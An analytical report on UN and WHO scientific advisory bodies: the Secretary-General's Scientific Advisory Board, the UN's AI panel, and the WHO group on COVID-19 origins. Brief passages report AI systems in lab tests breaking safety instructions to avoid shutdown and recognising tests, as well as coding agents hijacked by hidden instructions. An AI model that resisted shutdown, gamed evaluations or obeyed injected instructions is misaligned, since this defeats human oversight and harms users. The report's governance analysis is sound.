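Guterres promised a new board in *Our Common Agenda*, his 2021 plan for reforming the UN, and announced it on 3 August 2023 (United Nations, 2023). By then the UN had gone about six years without such a board. The terms of reference base the board's authority on the General Assembly's broad support for *Our Common Agenda*. But that support was for a long list of reforms, and it doesn't oblige any later Secretary-General to keep the board.

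### Members, staff and money

Under the United Nations' *Terms of Reference*, the Scientific Advisory Board combines outside scientists with the chief scientists of five UN agencies, the Secretary-General's technology envoy and the rector of the UN University. In early 2025 the board had seven outside scientists and seven UN officials, according to its *Bridging Science and Policy for Impact*. The outside scientists included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Fei-Fei Li, the ecologist Sandra Díaz and the Nobel laureate Thomas Südhof.

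Members are unpaid and must meet in person at least once a year. The terms of reference give them no fixed term of office. Two members serve as co-chairs for renewable one-year terms and set the board's priorities with the Secretary-General. Members must declare potential conflicts of interest, but the terms of reference do not specify who judges these declarations or whether the public may see them.

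A network of eleven scientific organisations, including the International Science Council, suggests experts to the board and comments on drafts. These organisations represent more than 100,000 scientists according to the board's leaflet, and over 200,000 according to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office, which handles the board's funding, but very few of those scientists can have worked on a brief.

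The Secretary-General's executive office and the UN University's Centre for Policy Research, a think tank inside the UN, jointly staff the UN Scientific Advisory Board's secretariat. The board thanks two donors on its website, the Italian foundation Fondazione Compagnia di San Paolo and the Quebec Research Fund. The Science and Diplomacy Joint Programme's *Annual Programme Narrative Progress Report* for 2025 lists $1 million from the foundation and $200,000 from the fund. The programme's approved budget is $2.14 million for about three years, less than a quarter of the IPCC's budget for 2027 alone.

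Relying on one foundation for most of the donations is a weakness, and the programme lists secure funding among its main challenges. Its staff also met an unnamed "private sector partner" to review the work and "align upcoming priorities". The partner may be the Italian foundation. If it is a company, the public should know which one, because the board advises on AI and biotechnology.

### From a subject to a published brief

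The brief on mirror life illustrates how the board works. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life on Earth mostly uses only one form of each. Mirror life would be built from the opposite forms.

Board members set priorities on the Secretary-General's advice, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Publications*. The secretariat keeps a list of possible subjects, drawn from suggestions by members and network organisations and from requests by UN leaders. Work on mirror life began in 2025. For each brief, researchers at the UN University review the literature and write a draft, and specialists discuss the subject at a roundtable. Teams in Brazil, Colombia and Uganda have also summarised the evidence for several briefs.

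The executive office then carries out what the programme calls a "risk review", which includes peer review through the network. The board published the mirror life brief on 9 March 2026. Staff normally post a finished brief online and translate it into the UN's six official languages. In 2025 they also sent nine briefs to the UN's resident coordinators, who lead its work in individual countries. Guterres received a dedicated briefing on two of the subjects, synthetic biology and neurotechnology.

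The risk review is the weakest point in the board's independence. The office that receives the advice also checks it before publication, and the programme does not explain what counts as a risk. The reviewers might sensibly be checking that a brief on dangerous biology contains nothing a terrorist could use, but they might also be looking for sentences that would annoy a powerful government. Outsiders can't tell, because the board's discussions and internal documents are confidential. The IPCC, by contrast, publishes its drafts and reviewers' comments.

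### What the briefs conclude about catastrophic risks

The board published twelve briefs between January 2025 and June 2026. Six of them bear on catastrophic risk.

| Subject | Published | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic biology | January 2025 | Rapid advances have growing consequences for health, security and the environment |
| Solar radiation modification | May 2025 | Reflecting more sunlight could cool the planet fairly quickly but might have many unintended effects |
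| Verification of frontier AI | June 2025 | Competition over the most advanced AI could become an arms race, and trusted ways to check claims about it could reduce tension |
| Mirror life | March 2026 | International safeguards should be in place well before anyone can create a mirror organism |
| AI deception | March 2026 | Widely used AI systems already show deceptive behaviour, and the risk will probably grow |
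| Earth system tipping points | June 2026 | Several major systems are at increasing risk of large changes that may be irreversible |

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* makes the most specific case. No mirror organism exists, and most experts think one is at least a decade away, but laboratories have built some of the parts, including enzymes that can copy mirror genetic material. A mirror microbe that could reproduce might spread through people or the environment, because immune systems and natural predators would struggle to stop it. The brief calls for red lines, better monitoring and perhaps a dedicated global forum. It treats mirror molecules that cannot reproduce as low-risk, which matters because they could make useful medicines.

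Unlike the IPCC, the board is free to recommend policies such as red lines. In its statement on open science, it also took a public position on how countries should share research (UN Scientific Advisory Board, 2025). Recommendations give officials something to act on, which the first board's general praise of science did not, but they also make it easier for opponents to treat the board as another campaign group.

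The debate over mirror life shows how this could happen. *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), published by GESDA, a Geneva foundation in the board's network, reports that public agencies in the United States, China and Europe funded early mirror biology. Much of the recent campaigning about its dangers has come from philanthropies and networks associated with people who worry about human extinction. The warnings may still be right, but a sceptical government will want to know who made them. Gérard Escher, a senior adviser at GESDA, argued for a few narrow red lines instead of a framework that tried to anticipate every danger.

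The board worked with the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany on a brief about tipping points. The United Nations University's *Earth system tipping points* summarises it. The chance of crossing these thresholds rises with warming, and one change can set off another. Polar ice sheets, coral reefs, the Amazon rainforest and ocean circulation are at increasing risk, although scientists are unsure when each might tip. The brief recommends that governments prepare for long-term changes before that uncertainty is resolved.

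The brief also warns that the tipping of any major Earth system would be "catastrophic", which is too loose a term for comparing risks. According to a 2025 scientific report cited in the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New UN brief highlights governance challenge of Earth system tipping points* (2026), warming had probably already passed the estimated tipping range for tropical reefs. Losing them would be a disaster for the people who depend on them, but would not by itself kill a tenth of humanity. In the same announcement, the institute credits its own research as the basis of the brief. Such expertise is useful, but a review by outside specialists would carry more weight with critics.

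The board has changed its wording on AI deception. One summary of its brief on the subject defines deception as behaviour that shapes others' beliefs in misleading ways. In a later version, the board adds that the behaviour does this "intentionally". This matters because researchers can observe that an AI system has misled someone but disagree about whether such systems have intentions at all. A panel with a longer review process might have settled on one definition first.

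None of the board's briefs covers nuclear war or natural pandemics, and the one on small nuclear reactors is about electricity. The board's remit is emerging science, which partly explains the gap. But the Secretary-General could also easily use his influence over its priorities to avoid subjects that would anger the permanent members of the Security Council, though there is no evidence that he has done so.

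The UN Scientific Advisory Board also surveyed 192 scientists and technologists about the next year and the next five years for *Horizon Scanning 2026* (2026). They considered gaps in governance, such as slow regulation and unequal access, the main source of risk, and wanted the UN to lead in five areas. Since they came through the board's own network, they may have been friendlier to the UN than scientists in general.

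### Is the design worth its weaknesses?

The board's main advantage is speed. It averaged about one brief every six weeks over those 18 months, while an IPCC assessment takes about seven years. AI can change a lot in that time, so a short brief may be more useful to an official than a thorough report that arrives late. But a brief is too short to assess thousands of papers or explain how each disagreement was resolved, so readers have to take more of it on trust.

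Including UN officials has advantages. The WHO's chief scientist knows what the agency can do in an outbreak and can take the board's advice back to colleagues. But officials hold their seats because of their jobs, so the rule that members act "in their personal capacity" is hard to apply to them. The technology envoy, for example, works for the Secretary-General and also advises him on AI. If the board considered whether the UN was the right place to govern a technology, about half its members would have a professional interest in the answer.

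The board's outside scientists are freer than its members from within the UN, since most have secure careers and are not paid by it. They could embarrass the UN by resigning publicly if officials distorted a finding, which gives them some protection, but they are unlikely to resign over a softened sentence. Publishing the drafts, review comments and members' declarations of interest would protect the board's credibility better than the threat of resignation, without slowing its work much.

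### Has a brief changed a decision?

According to the programme's report for 2025, the board finished nine briefs against a target of six, and presented its survey of emerging technology to the UN's senior managers in April. Staff made 26 connections between network organisations and UN country teams, two more than planned. They had planned four meetings with UN chief scientists but seem to have held only one, although one line of the report mentions quarterly meetings.

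The report concludes that all this "strengthened the integration of scientific expertise into UN decision-making", but it does not name a decision that changed as a result. The programme's own managers wrote the report and noted in it that nobody had yet carried out an evaluation.

Other evidence of the board's influence is no stronger. On 23 June 2026 Guterres warned about dying reefs and melting ice sheets in a speech in London, and the Potsdam Institute announced the tipping points brief the next day. He may have used a draft of the brief, but he had been giving similar warnings for years, and the speech doesn't show that the brief affected any decision. Participants at the Geneva event discussed the mirror life brief as part of a training programme, which shows that it attracted attention but not that any government or agency acted on it.

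Other UN advisory bodies share this problem. *Governing with Evidence* (Day, Dunton and Hamel, 2026), a review of how the UN uses science, found that most UN advisory bodies have little capacity to track their effect on international decisions and tend to count citations and press coverage instead. The finding is more credible because the lead author, Adam Day, heads the Geneva office of the research centre that helps run the board, so he had little reason to play down the board's influence.

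Private advice could have had undisclosed effects. Guterres might have dropped a plan after a briefing, for example. But even if the board convinces him, he cannot ban mirror life or inspect an AI company. He can only try to persuade governments, so the board's advice will change little unless they accept it too. A Secretary-General could publish a short reply to each brief within six months, so that outsiders could distinguish advice that UN leaders had rejected from advice they had ignored.

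### The board after Guterres

As of early December 2026, there was no public decision on whether the board would continue after Guterres's term ends on 31 December, and his successor had not been chosen. The Security Council's tenth straw poll, on 30 November, ended without agreement, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led with 11 of the 15 members in favour, but two of the five permanent members, any of whom can block a candidate, opposed her. Some diplomats thought an under-secretary-general might have to act as caretaker.

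The board's funding programme now runs until 31 December 2027, 18 months longer than planned. This gives the next Secretary-General time to decide whether to keep the board, and a caretaker would have little reason to close one funded mostly by donations. But the extension doesn't guarantee enough money or a Secretary-General who wants the advice. The first board also outlasted the term of the Secretary-General who created it, and spent most of that extra time waiting to hear whether it would continue.

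Scientists have tried to get commitments from the candidates. At a debate in Geneva in June, Robbert Dijkgraaf, the incoming president of the International Science Council, asked how they would make the role of science in the UN "stronger, more structural" (Chikumbi, 2026, *The next U.N. leader may need to be a science diplomat*).

The General Assembly could give the board a permanent mandate, which would stop a new Secretary-General from closing it at will. Governments would then probably want a say in its membership and subjects, and the board might lose some of its speed and freedom. A permanent science adviser's office, which the National Research Council recommended for major UN bodies in 2002, might be a better compromise. Its staff could continue the work when the Secretary-General changes, and each new Secretary-General could choose the outside scientists.

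## How is the UN's scientific panel on AI protected from governments and companies?

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is better protected from governments than from companies. Governments appoint its 40 members but have no vote on what they write. But several members work for large technology firms, and the companies that build the most advanced AI also produce much of the evidence about it. The panel's first publication, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), named its donors but included no member's declaration of interests.

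### What the founding resolution requires

An advisory body that Guterres set up in 2023 recommended an international scientific panel on AI, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. In September 2024, governments agreed to create one as part of the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments. The UN General Assembly set the panel's rules in 2025 in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*.

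The panel must produce one summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and it can issue thematic briefs in between. Like the IPCC, it may describe policies but not recommend them. It presents its report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting where governments, companies and other groups discuss how to govern AI.

Most of the resolution's safeguards leave a gap.

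| Rule | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Members serve in a personal capacity for three years | They can keep their jobs with companies or governments |
| No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation | One country's companies can employ members of several nationalities |
| UN employees may not be members | UN staff run the panel's secretariat and help to draft its reports |
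| Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, and members must keep their disclosures up to date | The resolution does not say who judges the disclosures or whether the public may see them |
| Voluntary contributions must be public | The preliminary report names the donors but not how much they gave |

The resolution gives governments no right to approve the text. Tony Oweke, the former negotiator, writes in a Council on Foreign Relations article that developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any such influence. There was wide agreement that the panel needed protection from big technology companies.

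Governments could not agree on detailed working rules for the panel, so it has to write its own, whereas member governments decide such rules for the IPCC. This makes it harder for a government to control the panel through procedure. But outsiders cannot tell whether the panel is following its rules unless it publishes them, as the United Kingdom urged it to do.

Governments also barred the panel from studying military uses of AI. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), a draft from June, described the compact's commitments as non-military. The final resolution went further and limited the panel's own activities to the non-military domain. The preliminary report therefore leaves out autonomous weapons and military use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons. The panel also cannot study the use of AI in commanding nuclear forces,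 one of the more direct ways AI could contribute to a global catastrophe.

### Forty members from more than 2,600 candidates

The Secretary-General's open call drew more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. He proposed 40 of them on 4 February 2026, and the General Assembly appointed them eight days later for terms ending in February 2029. Governments voted on the list as a whole, so the Secretary-General had more influence over the membership than any single government. The Group of 77 (2026), the developing countries' bloc, welcomed his list and said it had always wanted a transparent, inclusive and merit-based selection.

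The General Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The other 72 member states did not vote. The United States, which had asked for a recorded vote, and Paraguay voted against the list of members. The US representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. She objected to any attempt to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. She also said AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

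These objections concern the UN's role rather than the experts or their methods. They apply better to the Global Dialogue than to the panel, which has no power to regulate and is not allowed to recommend regulation. The United States had also let the UN General Assembly adopt the founding resolution without a vote six months earlier. But American opposition matters more than a count of two opponents suggests, because American companies build many of the leading AI models.

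Ukraine abstained because it saw a potential conflict of interest in the Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian institutions and helped manage a state-owned bank. The UN's account of the meeting gives no reasons for Paraguay's vote or Tunisia's abstention. The "personal capacity" rule cannot stop other countries from seeing a member as a representative of the state or company that employs them, as Ukraine's complaint illustrates.

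Because of the cap on nationality, the United States and China have only two members each, together a tenth of the seats, although they host about 90 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters. This makes the panel more legitimate in countries that only buy or borrow AI, but gives it less direct experience of building AI. The cap does less to limit American companies. Oweke counts four members at large US technology firms, and at least two of them must be nationals of other countries, since the panel has only two Americans.

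### A report written in about six weeks

The panel first met in March 2026 and had to report by early July, in time for the first Global Dialogue. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. According to a UN transcript of the launch, Ressa told reporters that the members wrote the report in about a month and a half.

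Bengio described the process to governments in June, at the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). Members formed seven working groups, on subjects from AI science to child safety. Each group had a volunteer to keep it on schedule, and any member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. At a meeting in Madrid in April, the panel created a small editorial group to handle urgent decisions. The panel held more than 60 online meetings in all.

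The panel's account of this process mentions no outside review, and describes consultation with external experts as something for later reports. The IPCC sends its chapters out for review twice. Outside reviewers might have caught some slips in the panel's preliminary report. Its executive summary says that over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, while a later chapter puts the figure at roughly 60 per cent since 1940, and only for the United States. The members also affirm their "broad, but not unilateral" agreement, where they presumably meant "unanimous". These mistakes are minor, but outside reviewers could also have checked for larger ones.

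UN staff were closer to the work than governments had intended. Oweke writes that governments wanted many agencies to contribute to the secretariat, rather than entrusting it to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. That office coordinated the secretariat anyway. Nine officials from other parts of the UN served as rapporteurs, and three people from the UN University helped with editing and drafting. Those three answered to the panel on matters of content, which gave its members some protection.

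In its report, the panel calls a UN-based platform for continuous talks between AI developers, governments and scientists a "promising option". It also suggests that the Secretary-General's proposed Global Fund on AI "may help" countries pool resources. There is no evidence that UN staff put these ideas in the text, and the panel's members may have agreed with them. However, the panel is not allowed to recommend policies, so it should be careful about praising the UN's own. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* criticises the fund on its merits, because a country can build data centres and still depend on American chips, cloud services and models.

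### What the panel says about severe risks

The preliminary report warns that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". These could come from people who misuse AI or from AI agents (systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision) that humans cannot control. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Some can also recognise when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring.

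The evidence is most concrete on computer security. Anthropic's Mythos model found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that people had missed for 27 years. The Firefox browser's developers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from about 20 to 30 a month in 2025, after they started using advanced models to look for them. Defenders can repair such flaws, but attackers with the same tools can exploit them. Attackers also got AI coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts by hiding instructions in material the agents read.

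The panel found that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make dangerous biological agents, but that the risk of a deliberate pandemic remains poorly understood. This is a fair account of how little is known about what could be the deadliest misuse of AI.

The preliminary report is more definite about safeguards. The leading companies hold back models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but each company sets its own thresholds and nobody outside verifies them. Governments and companies have created more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, such as laws, technical standards and codes of ethics, but rarely measure whether these work. The panel concluded that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

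Bengio said in the press release that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities increase (United Nations, 2026). A government cannot judge from this how likely the harm is. The panel did not estimate the chance of a catastrophe or use anything like the IPCC's fixed vocabulary for likelihood, so "may" could mean one chance in ten or one in ten thousand. Good estimates may be impossible, but the panel could still have rated its confidence in each finding.

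*UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) objects that the report emphasizes advanced AI and catastrophe, in line with the research interests of some prominent members, and treats existing harms more thinly. The complaint seems overstated, because the report has chapters on jobs, human rights and child safety. The paper is more convincing when it points out that the panel did not explain how it chose and ranked its topics.

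### Where the disagreements went

The panel's members understand their mandate as documenting disagreement as well as consensus. The preliminary report documents disagreement in published research, especially in economics. In one estimate, AI adds less than 1 per cent to productivity over ten years, while in another scenario output rises tenfold and wages fall sharply. But the report does not show where the members themselves disagreed. It contains no signed dissents, only a disclaimer that the members broadly agree and that none of them has to endorse every point.

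Ressa told governments that members had to "build toward the center" to reach agreement, so the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The same need for agreement kept faster ice loss out of the IPCC's 2007 sea-level range. Her description implies that some members thought the danger was greater than the report suggests, but it doesn't show how many or why.

At the launch, Bengio said that some researchers think AI progress has reached a plateau, while others expect AI to speed up its own development. He saw no evidence of a plateau but described himself as agnostic. The preliminary report lists self-improving agents as a possible long-term development but doesn't record how many panel members expect them. Since the risk of losing control of AI depends heavily on this question, a short table of members' forecasts would have been useful.

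### How governments responded

In the General Assembly on 19 June, Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries' bloc, thanked the panel for its work. According to Bengio, member states asked many questions about the gap between countries that build AI and those that depend on it. India was more guarded, and Parvathaneni (2026) said in *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel* that the panel's work should stay "firmly anchored" in the mandate governments had agreed.

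The panel presented its findings at the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The resolution does not ask governments to adopt or endorse the report there, so none had to say whether it accepted the findings. At the earlier launch, Guterres gave governments his own conclusion, "Do not wait," and then left the room out of respect for the panel's independence, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026).

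Companies had a more direct route to the UN that week through a new commission on AI, which the UN and its telecommunications agency convened. The commission was due to meet in Geneva on 8 July, according to Common Dreams. One of its co-chairs is the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and its members include the head of Amazon. The panel's conflict-of-interest rules do not apply to the commission.

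The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027. Bengio told governments that the panel might set up a way to consult outside experts before then. In the meantime, it is publishing thematic briefs, beginning with one on how OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face's systems.

Governments will soon have a chance to end the panel's work or change its terms. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) lists the second Global Dialogue for May 2027. The General Assembly can reconsider the panel's mandate in the session that begins that September, well before the members' terms end. If the 2027 report angers enough governments, they can act against the panel itself without having to edit the report. Members who want the panel to survive may bear this in mind as they write.

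### Companies hold the evidence and employ the experts

Private companies produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, according to the preliminary report. They design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. Outside researchers need the owner's permission to examine the inner workings of a closed AI model, whereas climate scientists can measure the temperature without asking an oil company.

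Tucker and colleagues criticise the panel for pointing out this problem and then relying on such evidence itself. The panel's section on Mythos, for example, draws on accounts by Anthropic, which built the model, and Mozilla, which used it on Firefox. But other programmers can check whether a reported software flaw exists. It is much harder to check a claim that a model *cannot* do something dangerous, or to find out about a test that a company never published. The panel could help readers by stating who produced the evidence for each major finding.

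The people with the most relevant experience often work for AI companies. The ozone treaty's technology panel relied on engineers from rival firms to check each other's claims. AI companies also compete, but they share an interest in avoiding costly regulation, so rivalry would not correct every bias. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* would have kept people with direct ties to industry or government off the main expert committee and allowed no more than three experts with industry ties in each working group. The General Assembly instead chose to require disclosure of such ties, which works only if somebody reviews what members disclose.

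Panel members can have conflicts of interest without working for a technology company. Bengio is also co-president of LawZero, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*. LawZero is a non-profit that works on AI safety, so it may attract more support when people worry about AI. In September 2026, Ahmed reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. Such ties do not show that anyone changed a finding. But if the panel had published its members' interests from the start, readers could have judged them without waiting for a journalist to investigate.

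The panel also depends on others for money. The UN asked its secretariat to support the panel from existing resources, and members are unpaid. The American Enterprise Institute's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* warns that this could make it hard for scientists in poorer countries to take part. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund built on technology wealth, supported the preliminary report. In June Bengio asked governments to keep paying for in-person meetings. Tucker and colleagues want donors to contribute to a common pool, so that no one can link a donation to a particular piece of work.

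Findings about AI also go out of date quickly. The preliminary report cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would become 3.3 to 8 times longer in the year between two annual reports, and would double in length at least 12 times over a seven-year IPCC cycle. Research on AI's effects is slower. Bengio said that studies of employment take one or two years, by which time the systems have improved. An annual report can therefore include recent findings on AI's capabilities but outdated findings on its effects on people.

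### A second report with the same leader

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned after hosting an AI safety summit in 2023. Its first full edition appeared in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. Governments nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but the writers have full discretion over the content. The report concentrates on the risks of general-purpose AI, while the UN panel also has to assess AI's benefits.

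Governments have about equally little control over the text of the UN panel's report and the International AI Safety Report. The UN panel has a stronger claim to legitimacy because the General Assembly appointed its members and every region has seats. The International AI Safety Report does not have to follow the UN's calendar or divide its authorship by nationality, which makes it easier to recruit specialists. Its methods have also had more time to develop.

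The panel's preliminary report and the International AI Safety Report are not independent confirmation of each other. The preliminary report cites the other for several of its central claims, including those about developer goodwill and the "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act without good evidence or wait until it may be too late. The same person also leads both, which avoids duplicated work but gives that person's judgement a lot of influence on both. Their agreement would be more informative if one of them had a different chair.

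### Does AI need an IPCC?

Technology executives Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt called for an AI equivalent of the IPCC in the *Financial Times* in October 2023. When the UN created its panel, both critics and supporters nicknamed it an "IPCC for AI", according to Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025). The name is misleading because the panel lacks the IPCC's most distinctive feature, a summary that governments approve.

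Supporters of an international assessment argue that most countries cannot evaluate advanced AI themselves. The preliminary report notes that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. A common assessment would give these countries an alternative to the claims of companies and powerful states. This is a strong argument for having a panel, but not for letting governments vote on its text.

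The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that an Advisory Council approve the final report by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority. The initiative argued that this suited AI because the panel would deal with issues far beyond those of a traditional scientific body. The rule would have prevented a single state from blocking a report, but it would also have let a large majority rewrite findings or outvote the few countries that could act on them.

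Bengio took the opposite view at the launch, arguing that truth gets distorted when it mixes with people's preferences. He cited the "political wrangling" over the IPCC's summaries. People who had seen the wrangling had advised the panel to keep science and policy apart. An AFP reporter objected that decades of describing climate science had not worked, and asked whether the panel should tell governments what to do. Bengio replied that governments could settle policy in the Global Dialogue and that scientists were free to campaign outside the panel.

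Keeping science and policy apart is hard. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) points out that the preliminary report defines AI as machines that perceive, learn and act, without mentioning the people who design and train them. He thinks the definition was meant to be neutral but obscures who is accountable when something goes wrong. One definition cannot shape policy as much as he fears, especially since the same report blames harm mainly on design and deployment decisions. But he is right that choosing a definition is partly a political act, even when no government is involved.

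Oweke thinks the panel's freedom from governments could let it work faster than the IPCC, but that it must earn political legitimacy through open procedures, proof of independence and a range of perspectives. That standard seems right. Line-by-line approval by governments would probably slow an annual report too much, and it would give the United States and China a say over sentences about their own companies. Publishing drafts and review comments, as the IPCC does, would suit the AI panel much better than holding IPCC-style approval sessions.

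## How do advisers assess pandemics and nuclear war when states hold the evidence?

Advisers on pandemics and nuclear war rely mainly on published research and models, because they cannot make a government hand over its records. These sources are better for estimating the effects of a nuclear war than for finding out how a pandemic began. In June 2025, after more than three years of work, a World Health Organization (WHO) expert group reported that it could not establish how COVID-19 first infected people, partly because governments had withheld evidence.

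### The group that investigated the origins of COVID-19

In May 2020, WHO's member governments asked it to find the source of the virus that causes COVID-19. A joint team of Chinese and international scientists investigated in China in early 2021, under terms WHO had agreed with the Chinese government. Staff at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied bat coronaviruses, assured the team that they followed proper safety procedures, but the team did not inspect the laboratories. It still called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". The report led WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, and others to call for China to be more open, according to CIDRAP's *Report on COVID origins highlights clues to animal-human jump*.

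Later in 2021 Tedros set up the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO) to design a general method for tracing new diseases, which it published in 2024, and to apply that method to COVID-19. More than 700 people applied to join, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *WHO announces members of its Scientific Advisory Group*, and 27 served.

Under WHO's *Terms of Reference for the Scientific Advisory Group* (2021), WHO appoints SAGO's members for two years at a time. They serve as individuals, without pay, and may not take instructions from any government. Governments have no vote on SAGO's reports, but WHO can dismiss a member whenever WHO's interests require it, and it decides whether to publish what the group writes. There is no sign that WHO used these powers to soften the 2025 report.

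WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), which SAGO wrote, lists the main requests for evidence and what became of them.

| What WHO asked for | Government | Outcome by June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 genetic sequences of the virus from early patients | China | Not shared |
| Details of the animals sold at markets in Wuhan and the farms that supplied them | China | Not shared |
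| Staff health records, safety records and audits from laboratories in Wuhan | China | Refused |
| The evidence behind US government reports on the virus's origins | United States | Not shared |
| The evidence behind a German government report | Germany | The government replied that it was still preparing the report |

SAGO had no original raw data from any source, so governments other than China's also withheld evidence. But China's records mattered most because the first known cases were in Wuhan. China proposed that investigators look at coronavirus laboratories in other countries instead. In April 2025 it declared in a white paper that its part of the search was finished and that the virus had reached China on imported frozen goods. SAGO found no new evidence in the paper to support this.

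An earlier outbreak shows what the missing animal records might have revealed. When the related disease SARS reappeared in late 2003, Chinese authorities tested animals at a market in Guangdong, found the virus in 14 of 18, and then took samples at breeding farms in 12 provinces. In Wuhan, officials closed the Huanan seafood market on 1 January 2020 and tested 457 animals in and around it. All the tests were negative, but they covered few of the species that catch the COVID-19 virus easily, and traders had probably already removed many of the animals. SAGO has seen no test results from the farms that supplied the market.

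### What SAGO concluded, and who disagreed

SAGO judged that the available evidence best supported spread from animals to people, either directly from bats or through another species. Of 923 samples taken from surfaces, drains and equipment at the Huanan market, 73 contained the virus. Some came from stalls that also had DNA from raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus, but an infected trader could also have left it there. About a third of the 174 earliest known patients had a link to the market, while 45 per cent had not been to any market.

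The group could neither confirm nor rule out a laboratory accident, because it had no records to check. It found no scientific support for the claim that someone had engineered the virus, and no new evidence for the frozen-goods theory.

SAGO treated laboratory accidents more carefully than the joint team had in 2021. Neither group had seen the laboratories' records, but SAGO did not treat the absence of evidence as a reason to call an accident unlikely. Its independence improved the wording of its conclusion but did not give the group any more evidence. The comparison between the two main explanations is also uneven, because some evidence about the market became public but the laboratories' records did not. The judgement that one is "best supported by the available evidence" therefore partly reflects what governments chose to release.

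Of the 27 members, 23 signed the report. Three members, who worked at institutions in China, Russia and Cambodia, asked WHO not to list them as authors. A fourth, Carlos Morel, made the same request and resigned two weeks before publication. María Guzmán, a Cuban virologist, signed, but a footnote records that she opposed evaluating the possibility of a laboratory accident. Tedros told reporters that some disagreement was "to be expected", according to Global News.

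SAGO's rules provide for recording minority opinions, and the footnote about Guzmán does this well. But the report does not explain whether the other four withheld their names because they rejected the findings or because they thought signing would cause them trouble at home. A sentence of explanation from each would have helped, although a member who feared signing might not have wanted to write one.

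Global Issues' *Four Years Later, Still No Clarity* (2025) quotes a critic who thought the report added "almost nothing" to the work of a few independent investigators. The critic is roughly right about the evidence. The report is mainly valuable for its list of what is missing, which has more authority coming from an international group than from one researcher or a rival government.

WHO invited applications for a second group in July 2025. Its *Public notice of proposed second term members of Scientific Advisory Group* (2026) names 24 people to serve until 2028, including eight from the first group. None works at an institution in mainland China or Russia, though one is based in Hong Kong. The new group may find it easier to agree on a text, but it will have fewer informal contacts with the scientists who hold the Chinese data.

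### The emergency committee of January 2020

Several years before SAGO's assessment, another group of WHO advisers had to judge the same outbreak as it happened. Under the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, the director-general convenes an emergency committee to advise on whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern". In 2020 this was the highest alert WHO could declare. The director-general chooses the committee's members, who should include at least one expert nominated by the affected country, and makes the final decision.

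The committee on COVID-19 first met on 22 and 23 January 2020. China had reported 557 confirmed cases and 17 deaths, and a few cases had appeared in other countries. Members knew that people were infecting each other. An early estimate was that each patient infected 1.4 to 2.5 others, and about a quarter of confirmed cases were severe. WHO staff had just made a two-day visit to Wuhan. The committee was divided, and several members thought it too early to declare an emergency. Some also disliked having to choose between declaring a full emergency and declaring nothing.

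When the committee met again on 30 January, China had 7,711 confirmed cases, nearly 14 times as many as at the previous meeting, and 170 people had died. There were 83 cases in 18 other countries, and the virus had spread between people in three of them. The committee recommended declaring an emergency, and Tedros declared one the same day.

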